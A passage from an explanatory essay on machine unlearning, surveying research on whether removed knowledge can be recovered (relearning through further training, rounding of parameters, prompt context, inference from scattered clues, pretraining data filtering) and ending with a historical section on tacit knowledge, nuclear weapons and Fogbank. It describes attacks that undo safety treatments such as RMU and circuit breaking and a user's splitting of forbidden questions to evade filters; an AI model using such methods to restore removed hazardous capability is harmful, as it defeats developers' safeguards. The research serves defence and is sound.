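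Deeb and Roger also had no version of Llama 3 that had never learned the years, so they had to assume the events were independent of each other. They did have such a control for the random birth years of invented people, which they taught to Llama 3 in a short extra round of training. Without that round, the model answered at most 31.2% of the held-back birthdays correctly after training on the others. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers did much better here, with recovery rates below 35%, close to what a model that had never learned the birthdays would get, but RMU's rate stayed high.

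The methods therefore performed best in the tests with the cleanest control. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short extra round of training changes a model only superficially, and that such changes are easier to reverse. If they are right, tests that use invented facts, including TOFU's fictitious authors, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from a model's main training.

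### Unusual aeroplanes

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain without the forget set, which provides the control that Deeb and Roger lacked in their test with years. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) used 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes as the forget set, taken from CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Ordinary pictures would not have worked as a test, because a classifier retrained without them recognises them anyway.

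The retrained classifier got slightly under half of the unusual aeroplanes right. Several approximate methods brought the original classifier down to about the same level, so by this measure they had succeeded. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all these classifiers further on the retained pictures only. The retrained classifier's accuracy on the aeroplanes did not change, but some of the classifiers altered by the approximate methods rose to nearly 100%.

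Since the deleted pictures all had the same label, a treated classifier might have improved just by labelling more pictures "aeroplane". Siddiqui and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes. Many methods again allowed almost complete recovery, while the retrained classifier's accuracy stayed low. The results were similar with a larger network and other collections of pictures. TAR, a method designed to make language models resist such recovery, added no resistance here.

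The recovery was somewhat weaker when new pictures from the same classes replaced the retained ones. Perhaps the classifier's responses to the deleted pictures were linked to its responses to the retained pictures it had learned alongside them, so further training on the retained pictures strengthened both.

### Copying a model into fresh parameters

If altering a trained model leaves so much information behind, a developer could instead start with new parameters and copy only the model's behaviour. Distillation does this by training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.

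In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model that gives the right outputs has lost the underlying information. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. The English-only model served as the reference for what retraining without Korean would produce. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on both English and Korean text, until almost no difference remained.

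A model that knew English and Korean was trained to copy an English-only teacher. When both were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the teacher. A student that started from random parameters and copied the same teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The same thing happened with arithmetic, when multiplication and division were removed and addition and subtraction were kept.

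The formerly bilingual model came very close to meeting Cao and Yang's standard of matching predictions, at least on the kinds of text Lee and colleagues used. But it still had an advantage in Korean, which appeared as soon as they trained it further. A full comparison with the retraining reference therefore has to include how the two models respond to more training, not just whether their outputs match.

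A developer who wants to remove Korean normally has no English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean with existing unlearning methods and distilled the suppressed model into a new, untrained one. The new model relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed one, and in some cases almost as slowly as the model trained without Korean.

This probably works because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it can't learn information that is in the teacher's parameters but doesn't appear in those outputs. Information that does appear there may still pass to the student. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with RMU still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and distillation then gave less protection.

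Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also devised a compromise called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model and then uses distillation to repair it. The damaged parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ determines how much of the old model to discard. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, every parameter shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. With both set to 1, nothing of the old model is left. More damage gives more resistance to relearning but takes longer to repair.

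At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of the model trained on filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation, a modest reduction for a method meant to replace retraining. It reduces labelling much more, because the developer has to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, while filtering requires labelling all of it. A company that already distils its large models into cheaper ones could, at little extra expense, suppress the unwanted knowledge before distilling.

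The Korean experiment used models with only 100 million parameters. On Gemma 2, an existing Google model with about two billion, UNDO still slowed relearning. But it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data.

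### How far to move the parameters

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the classifiers that recovered most were generally those whose parameters had changed least. One of their methods adds random noise to every parameter and then trains on the retained pictures, without using the forget set. Another pushes the parameters directly away from their old values. Both made recovery much harder, but the most resistant classifiers were also the least accurate on new pictures.

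Distance can't be the whole explanation, because wrecking a model also moves it a long way. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) propose a score that is high when a treatment mainly changes parameters that matter more for the deleted material than for the rest. Across 30 treated language models, the rank correlation with how much the models later recovered was −0.78 for their score and −0.36 for distance. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with higher values always recovered less. Without the models treated by the researchers' own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

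Their method sets the selected parameters to zero (pruning). They tested it on TOFU, which let them put a retrained model through the same further training. The table gives their results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model before and after training on a mixture of deleted and retained material. A lower extraction score means the model reproduces less of the deleted answers.

| Model | Extraction score before | Extraction score after | General ability after |
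|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the deleted authors | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.597 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.601 |
| NPO, which penalises the deleted answers | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.600 |
| Gentler pruning | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.526 |
| Strongest pruning | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.463 |

The retrained model's extraction score hardly changes, so the further training taught very little by itself. The RMU model's score starts fairly close to the retrained model's and ends more than ten times higher. The strongest pruning comes closest to the retrained model's score, but it removes more than a fifth of the model's general ability. Gentler pruning removes about half as much ability, but the final extraction score is nearly three times the retrained model's.

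*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) maximises the time a model takes to relearn deleted material, and one step of its method repeatedly mixes the parameters with random values. Slow relearning is a risky target by itself, because a model that had become bad at learning anything would do well on it. A retrained model learns the deleted material at an ordinary speed, so a treated model that learns it more slowly also does not match the retraining reference.

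### Still there, or only close by?

In some of these experiments, the treatment may have removed the fact but left the parameters so close to their old values that a little more training returned them to those values. Fast recovery would then be evidence only that the model was near a state that held the information.

The two readings are largely equivalent for facts that the new data don't teach. Suppose one copy of a model learns that an invented woman was born in 1962, and a second copy learns that she was born in 1971. A developer applies unlearning to both until neither gives a year. Both copies then train on the same list of other people's birthdays, after which the first answers 1962 and the second 1971. Because the new data were identical, the difference must have come from the parameters that remained after unlearning. A model whose parameters are near the 1962 state instead of the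 1971 state still holds the information in some form, even if it couldn't use it to answer.

The general argument takes one line. Let $\theta_u$ be the treated parameters, $T$ the new data, $\theta_T$ the parameters after training on $T$, and $Y$ the missing answer. If $T$ reveals nothing about $Y$, then

$$I(\theta_T; Y) \le I(\theta_u; Y \mid T)$$

because a calculation can't create information about $Y$ that its inputs don't contain. In principle $T$ could act as a key to something that the treated parameters hold in scrambled form, but $T$ alone can't supply the answer.

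The experiment with unusual aeroplanes fits this argument, since the retrained classifier learned nothing about the deleted pictures from the same further training. Siddiqui and colleagues also have evidence that the treated classifiers were close to the original in a stronger sense than distance. They mixed the parameters of two classifiers in varying proportions and measured the accuracy of each mixture. They found no drop in accuracy between the original and a classifier treated with SCRUB, one of the vulnerable methods. Accuracy collapsed between the original and the retrained classifier, although both had started training from the same random values. SCRUB had therefore left the classifier in its old valley, one of the valleys that make deep networks hard to retrace. This closeness seems to explain well how the deleted pictures came back, and it is also how the information survived.

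Some language models recover removed knowledge without further training. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that storing a treated model's parameters with less precision can be enough. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that unlearning changes the parameters of very large models so slightly that rounding returns them to their old values. Rounding adds no information, so the knowledge must have been recoverable from the treated parameters. Rounding had no such effect on Siddiqui and colleagues' own image classifiers.

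Nearness is a more serious alternative when the new training does teach the missing material, as in the Korean experiment. A model once trained on Korean may have kept a general ability to handle languages whose word order differs from that of English. It would then learn both Korean and Japanese faster than an English-only model, even if it had kept nothing specific to Korean. Comparing it with an English-only model therefore can't show whether it kept anything specific to Korean, but comparing it with a model that had learned and lost Japanese might.

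Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, made a comparison like this with speech recognition models. They trained a model on German and then only on French. Its accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% it would have got from shuffled sound. Across their experiments, models relearned a lost first language 14% faster than models without the early exposure learned it. They also relearned it faster than models first trained on a related language, such as English instead of German, so the early training had left something specific to the lost language.

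Plantinga and colleagues then found traces of the first language mainly in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. When they replaced these layers with layers from a model that had never changed languages, much of the advantage disappeared. Their models forgot because of ordinary training on a new language, but researchers could use both checks on a model after unlearning. If replacing a few layers removes the advantage, those layers probably carried it.

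Arbitrary details would allow a stricter check. A model might once have learned that the invented woman was born in 1962. If the treated model learns 1962 as her birth year faster than it learns 1971, a general ability to learn birth years can't explain the difference. The model must have retained some information about the original year.

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue that several current methods turn words from the forget set into triggers, so that a single one in an unrelated question can spoil the model's answer. They conclude that the methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Spoiled answers alone don't prove this, because a method could erase knowledge and create triggers at the same time. But if the method mostly adds a new response, as extinction seems to do in Bouton's rats, training that weakens the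 response would expose the original knowledge.

### When nothing comes back

A failure to relearn is weaker evidence than a success, because the wrong training may not recover knowledge the model still has. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that recovery depended heavily on whether the new sentences had the same grammatical form as the deleted ones. Sentences in the form of the test questions recovered much less. A researcher who tried only those might have concluded that more of the knowledge was gone.

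Chen and colleagues describe a more basic limit. In an ordinary layer of a network, training changes a parameter only if the new data activate the input connected to it. If only the deleted material activates certain inputs, training on other material barely affects the parameters connected to them. A treatment that changed only those parameters could survive such training whether it had destroyed the information or only blocked access to it. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained their models on deleted material.

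Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss facts that are hidden separately, each in a different part of a model's parameters. To see how well the test would do in a difficult case, they taught a model random birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers. They then suppressed some of the birthdays while changing only the second half, so they knew that the first half still held them all. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. After training on some of the suppressed birthdays, the model got 83% of the rest right. The test had detected information that was certainly there, but knowledge that survives ordinary unlearning may be hidden in ways that are harder to detect.

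The same design is hard to use for abilities. To test whether a model had lost the ability to program, Deeb and Roger would have to train it on some programming tasks that didn't help it with the others. They doubt that such a set would be easy to assemble, since practice at some programming tasks usually helps with the rest. If the model could program again after the training, it might have kept the ability or relearned it from the examples.

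## Working out again what was removed

A relearning test can show that a treatment left information behind. But even if the treatment left nothing, and the result is exactly the model that training without the unwanted material would have produced, that model might still be able to infer the material.

### The big striped cat

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) illustrate this point in *UnUnlearning* with an imaginary model that has six basic ideas: ears, eyes, tails, being big, being striped and galloping. It builds three concepts from them. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

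Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to reason about tigers and removes that concept perfectly. "Cat" stays because users are allowed to ask about cats, and "big" and "striped" stay because the model needs them to reason about zebras. If a user then writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model would also lose the ability to reason about zebras.

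Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, which means using the prompt to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the treated one, $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material and $c$ the text that the user adds, then

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(c + \hat{X})$$

With a little help, the treated model responds as the original did without help.

As the words "or never had" imply, exact unlearning doesn't solve the problem. It gives the developer a model that never trained on tigers, which matches the retraining reference, but that model still knows about cats and stripes, so the same sentence works on it. A better method wouldn't help, because no method can remove tigers more thoroughly than leaving them out from the start.

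Shumailov and colleagues count whatever is in the prompt as part of a model's knowledge. Frise's theory of forgetting covers only internal access, but a developer who worries about what people could do with the model's help won't care much where the information came from.

The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because in it a tiger is just a big striped cat. Real tigers live in Asia, hunt mostly alone and carry their young for a little over three months, and none of this follows from cats, size and stripes. The user would have to supply those facts too, and would then learn nothing from the model. The danger lies in cases where a short hint lets the model work out a great deal that the user didn't know.

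### A birthday and a theorem

Shumailov and colleagues apply their argument only to what they call content regulation, in which a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, such as help with a weapon. Unlearning for this purpose has to prevent a kind of output, wherever the model gets the information. Their definitions suggest that they exclude privacy because unlearning for privacy is data deletion, which succeeds if the resulting model matches the retraining reference, whatever that model might later do with a prompt.

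Often the removed information also can't be worked out from what the model still knows. Suppose a developer deletes a private person's date of birth. The model may still know that she left school in 1998 and infer that she was born around 1980, but it can't work out the day, because nothing it knows about schools, calendars or biology favours one day much over another. Even with the right year, its guess would be correct about 0.3% of the time, and a more intelligent model would do no better. A user can have the model repeat the date by putting it in the prompt, but only if he already knows it.

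Now suppose the developer removes Pythagoras's theorem, that $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ in a right-angled triangle whose longest side is $c$. A model that still knows how to calculate areas can recover it. Four copies of the triangle fit into the corners of a square with sides of length $a + b$, and they leave a tilted square with sides of length $c$ in the middle. So

$$(a+b)^2 = 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}ab + c^2$$

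The left side multiplies out to $a^2 + 2ab + b^2$, and subtracting $2ab$ from both sides leaves the theorem. The developer could also remove knowledge of areas or algebra, but the theorem has hundreds of other proofs.

If $Y$ is the missing item and $R$ is everything the model retains, the remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is $H(Y \mid R)$. In the birthday example, this is about 8.5 bits for the day of the year, and no amount of calculation with $R$ will reduce it. For the theorem, it is zero if $R$ includes the axioms of geometry, because the theorem follows from them and the model only has to derive it.

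This also reveals a limit to Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, which depends on imagining that the fact had been different. Pythagoras's theorem couldn't have been false with the same axioms, so there is no alternative case to compare. A developer can remove only a stored statement or proof that lets the model skip deriving the theorem.

Whether the tiger argument applies to a piece of missing information therefore depends on whether the model can derive it from what it keeps. Privacy is only a rough guide to what can be derived. In the example from Cooper and colleagues, the illness that a model infers from similar patients is private but partly derivable. Some dangerous information, such as a password or the result of an experiment that no theory predicts, can't be derived any more than a birthday can.

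### Facts that imply one another

Many facts fall between the birthday and the theorem. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of 100 fictional people, with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. A set of 48 rules connects the relationships, but none of the rules can be used to deduce anyone's birth year. Suppose unlearning removes the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child from a model, but leaves the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband. Anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can deduce the one that was removed.

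Wu and colleagues say that a model has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ only if nobody could deduce it from what remains. If $K$ is the set of facts the model knew, $U$ the set it has lost, and $\Omega$ adds everything that follows by the rules $\mathcal{R}$, the condition is

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, \mathcal{R})$$

Like Ana outside the restaurant, the developer has to choose what else to give up. For more than half of the facts, a computer search found between 6 and 17 different ways to make that choice without removing more than necessary.

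The researchers tried four unlearning methods, including Eldan and Russinovich's, on four language models. The methods could remove a single target relationship, but they either left enough information for someone to deduce it or destroyed more than 20% of the facts the model should have kept.

The rule about husbands has exceptions, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son by an earlier marriage. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) has a similar example, in which a model forgets that Mount Fuji is a volcano but knows that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites also form craters, so the crater doesn't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano. Outside mathematics, what a model retains usually makes the missing fact more probable without proving it, so derivability comes in degrees.

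*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes deep unlearning as tracing a fact back to the premises that support it to find which ones to remove. That is practical for a family tree with 48 rules, but nobody has a complete list of the rules that connect one part of chemistry to another.

In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes applying the idea to theorems by removing a theorem, its paraphrases and the intermediate results that lead to it, then asking the model to prove it again from permitted axioms. He wants to find out whether AI models can discover things or only recall them, but has no results yet. Complete removal would also include the axioms, since they lead to the theorem too, and would therefore delete most of mathematics. To avoid this, Yang has to make a deliberate exemption for the axioms.

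### A city known only by its distances

Wu and colleagues' deductions start from facts that someone could list. Clues can also be scattered over thousands of documents, none of which reveals the missing fact on its own. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would put such clues together. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further training on statements such as that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. The label stood for Paris, but the documents didn't include that fact. Four other labels stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and each city had about 5,000 statements. Every statement gave the distance to a place at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers altered the distances slightly so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

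In principle, three exact distances from known places are usually enough to find a city. Each distance puts the city on a circle around one of those places, two circles generally cross at two points, and the third circle picks out one of them. But the model was trained on these statements one at a time. When the researchers asked it to name City 50337, the prompt contained no distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Across ten trained models, the right city was named 56% of the time on average. The model could also use what it had inferred to answer a question about which food was common there, giving the right dish a probability of 57% when the options included dishes from neighbouring countries.

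Four further tasks used coins and simple mathematics. In one, the model was trained on individual coin flips and had to learn whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Of the 24 trained models, 22 could be matched to the correct coin from the probabilities they gave. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

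They also tried putting up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt instead of training on them, and GPT-3.5 did worse than it had after training. This is slightly surprising because the tiger argument treats the prompt as the easy way to restore removed knowledge. But a model can use a plain definition directly, whereas it has to infer the fact from raw evidence, and here too GPT-3.5 wasn't allowed to write down its reasoning.

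The model already had information about Paris and lacked only the connection between Paris and a label. Recognising a familiar city is easier than working out a procedure one has never seen. The training documents were also nearly all clues, whereas clues on the web are mixed with a vast amount of other text. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability to combine clues unreliable and thought that models of the time were unlikely to show it in cases that matter for safety. Still, the experiment shows that any filter that judges documents one by one may let through a collection that reveals a fact no single document contains.

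### Models that never read the papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a whole subject out of a model from the beginning. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data that excluded documents about biology that people could misuse. They measured the effect with biology questions from WMDP, which are a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

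The filter first looked for technical terms from a list. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of them, 8% to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The resulting models are close to retraining references for a subject, if the subject is defined by which documents the filter flags. The list probably also caught some harmless material, as any such list would.

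A model can beat chance on WMDP without the knowledge it tests. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model can't compare the options. In that format, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and the filtering did not appear to damage their general knowledge.

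The researchers then gave the models up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the subject and then received a protective treatment. One such treatment, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text about the subject. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge. The filtered models behaved as a model that never had the information should behave in a relearning test.

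O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but no defence held when the researchers both trained the models further and gave them the summaries.

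This confirms the least worrying form of the tiger argument. The summaries contained the answers, so the models only had to read them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could find and read such material without a model. The researchers didn't test whether a filtered model could work out the answers from ordinary biology. Their models would have been poorly suited to such a test because they were small and hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

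Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into toxicity than models trained with it. They suggest that scientific facts are precise and come from a few documents, while toxicity requires no precise knowledge. Derivability would explain the difference, because a model can work out an insult from ordinary language alone.

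### Problems nobody had solved

A known theorem is a poor test of what a model can work out, because the model may be reproducing a proof from its training data. An unsolved problem avoids this, because training data can't contain a proof that nobody has found. The model is then in the same position as if a known proof had been perfectly removed.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published the results of such a test on 1 September 2026 in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. The test used 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets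 a computer check every step.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other recent models settled none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five, including a conjecture from 1931 that it disproved. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report that Astra disproved some conjectures more than once. It disproved one in all six of its attempts, and on a first reading they found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs. So even if a developer had removed the ideas behind one argument, the model might have found another. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that a solution to an open problem may only combine known techniques, without any significant new idea. This matters less for unlearning than for judging whether AI can be original, because a model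 can recover what it lost by recombining what it kept.

The models had some advantages in this test. They had the exact statement of each conjecture and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, and nobody had removed any neighbouring results. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so a model that can settle a conjecture by reasoning can't necessarily work out the behaviour of a substance that nobody has measured.

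What models can derive also changes quickly. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. In the earlier notation, the uncertainty about a provable theorem was always zero. Proving the theorem takes less work as models reason better, but better reasoning doesn't make a random birthday easier to guess.

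### What delay is worth

Removing knowledge from a model may still be worthwhile even if the model can work it out again, because working it out can cost far more than recalling it. Epoch's main run cost about $20,000 and settled two conjectures, or roughly $10,000 each. A model that had learned the proofs in training could have written them out for a tiny fraction of that.

Lower reliability can matter more than cost. Lean rejects every false proof, so Astra's failures wasted only money. Most practical subjects have no such checker, and a user who lacks the knowledge can't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Suppose a task has five steps that all have to be right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task about 95% of the time. If it has to work out each step and gets each one right only 80% of the time, it completes the task about 33% of the time.

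O'Brien and colleagues make a similar case for filtering. They concede that 10,000 steps of training is not very much, and their own attack took about 17 hours on two processors. Finding the right text would be harder for an attacker. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they think collecting good training material on a truly dangerous subject could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. They add that nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on such a collection relates to the damage it does.

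They even find a use for a model's ability to learn from its prompts. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could let approved researchers connect it to a database on the sensitive subject and deny everyone else that access. This works only if the company controls what goes into the prompt, which it can't do once it has published the model.

Shumailov and colleagues want filters on prompts and answers for much the same reason, though they expect filters to be imperfect too. A user may split a forbidden question into several harmless ones, and he may infer from a refusal that he is on the right track. They call unlearning an "incomplete solution", which is compatible with valuing the delay. But they also question whether it has a long-term future as the main tool for controlling content. The case for delay is weaker over the long term, because once one person has worked out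 a dangerous result and published it, everyone else can paste it into a prompt.

How long removal delays a model from working out the missing knowledge therefore depends on what the developer removes. If the knowledge follows from ordinary science, the delay will shrink as models get better at reasoning. The delay may last much longer if the knowledge is a measurement, or the kind of practical skill that a whole society can lose even though its textbooks survive.

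## Nuclear weapons and the loss of know-how

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if everyone stopped designing and building atomic bombs for long enough, perhaps two generations, the world would lose part of what it takes to make one. Anyone who wanted the bomb back would then have to reinvent it instead of just copying it. The bomb is nevertheless the usual example of knowledge that nobody can take back. A group of prominent American defence scholars likened its discovery to that of fire and wrote that it "cannot be undone".

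### What the textbooks leave out

Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it. Nobody has put tacit knowledge fully into words, and perhaps nobody could. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they do it, and they teach their children by running alongside them rather than giving them written instructions.

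The two kinds of knowledge disappear in different ways. Widely copied texts would survive almost anything short of a social catastrophe, but a skill lasts only as long as people practise it and pass it on. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a revised version of the article, gives the example of making flint tools, a skill industrial societies lost long ago. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered it, but they can't be sure they work flint as their ancestors did, because there are no instructions to check against.

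The definition of tacit knowledge covers both knowledge that nobody could write down and knowledge that nobody has written down yet. The difference matters for uninvention because a laboratory could save the second kind by interviewing its staff before they retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi also call tacit knowledge a major barrier to capturing human knowledge in artificially intelligent machines, although a machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules first.

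### What the designers said

Their evidence begins with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first bombs. By 1943, physicists understood the science well enough that some expected the rest to be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious" once the material was available. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

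This shows that knowing the physics wasn't enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the missing knowledge might simply have been explicit, textbook knowledge of metallurgy and engineering, though they think the historical record is against this.

Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories give more direct evidence about knowledge that people can't write down. By the 1980s, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines. They said these programs only approximated reality, and that knowing when to trust them took experience. A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained, largely by working with senior designers. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic".

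The designers had a motive for saying this, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and their case was stronger if their craft depended on tests. But the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement was important, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have had an interest in claiming the programs were enough.

An earlier pause in testing suggests that people may not notice when their judgement is getting worse. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. Staff recalled that confidence in the calculations grew during the pause, especially among younger staff after some senior colleagues had left. A later test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. American testing stopped again in 1992, and Gusterson (2005) describes laboratories trying to use simulation to train a new generation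 to maintain weapons it can't test.

### Copying somebody else's bomb

If written instructions were enough, later countries should have built the bomb much faster than the first, especially if they had its plans. MacKenzie and Spinardi give these approximate dates.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
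| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed written description |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No significant contact with bomb designers |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and some data, but little from bomb designers |

The Soviet description came from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and spy. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people, he had to explain why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said Fuchs's information hadn't substantially reduced the experimental work.

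More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had not worked on everything and didn't know how to make some of the components. The bomb they eventually tested differed from the one they had meant to copy. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still took several years to get part of it to work.

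The dates are weaker evidence than they look because each of these countries also had to produce the nuclear material, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The countries also differed in how much money they had and how urgently they wanted a bomb. For these reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to say how many months or years it takes to design one.

Some of the record also counts against the idea that the essential skills are tacit and can't be learned from documents. The first test in every later country seems to have worked, which would be surprising if that were true. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the transition faster than it had. At Livermore, a second American laboratory, staff could read what Los Alamos had written but had poor relations with the people there, and their first three tests were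 failures or disappointments. These failures don't show that copying from documents is hard, because Livermore had chosen to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos.

### Making Fogbank again

No country that built the bomb has stopped all nuclear weapons work for two generations, so the uninvention thesis is still a prediction. Fogbank, a classified material used in some American warheads, is a smaller test. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes what happened when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed more Fogbank to refurbish a submarine warhead called the W76.

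The government had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. Production ended in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant survived when the facilities were torn down. By the time the W76 programme began in 2000, almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007, the NNSA found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready a year late.

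GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, but not all of it was due to lost knowledge. Solving the production problems took $22 million. The NNSA spent another $23 million on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping its assembly plant ready while it waited. GAO also blames the delay on poor management, and notes that the year lost in opening the new plant matches the programme's delay almost exactly. The NNSA had interrupted work at the pilot plant to pay for other programmes. It had also dropped the idea of a substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, the NNSA warned that assumptions like "we did it before so we can do it again" are often wrong.

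The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. Its statement, reprinted in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), attributes the trouble to having to rebuild production from nothing and says that the loss of experienced staff made this harder. The Center concluded that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of expertise. This goes too far, since GAO says that the NNSA lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank when it drew up its plans. Better management might have avoided the delay, but the NNSA would still have had to learn the process again.

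The NNSA and GAO disagree about whether knowledge was lost, but they agree that experienced people had gone and that this made the work harder. An organisation can have a recipe and nobody who can follow it. The loss was also reversible, since the new Fogbank is, according to the NNSA, at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* complains that people used the loss of Fogbank to argue for new kinds of warhead, when the existing programme only needed to give Fogbank production some priority.

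### Why a second attempt is easier

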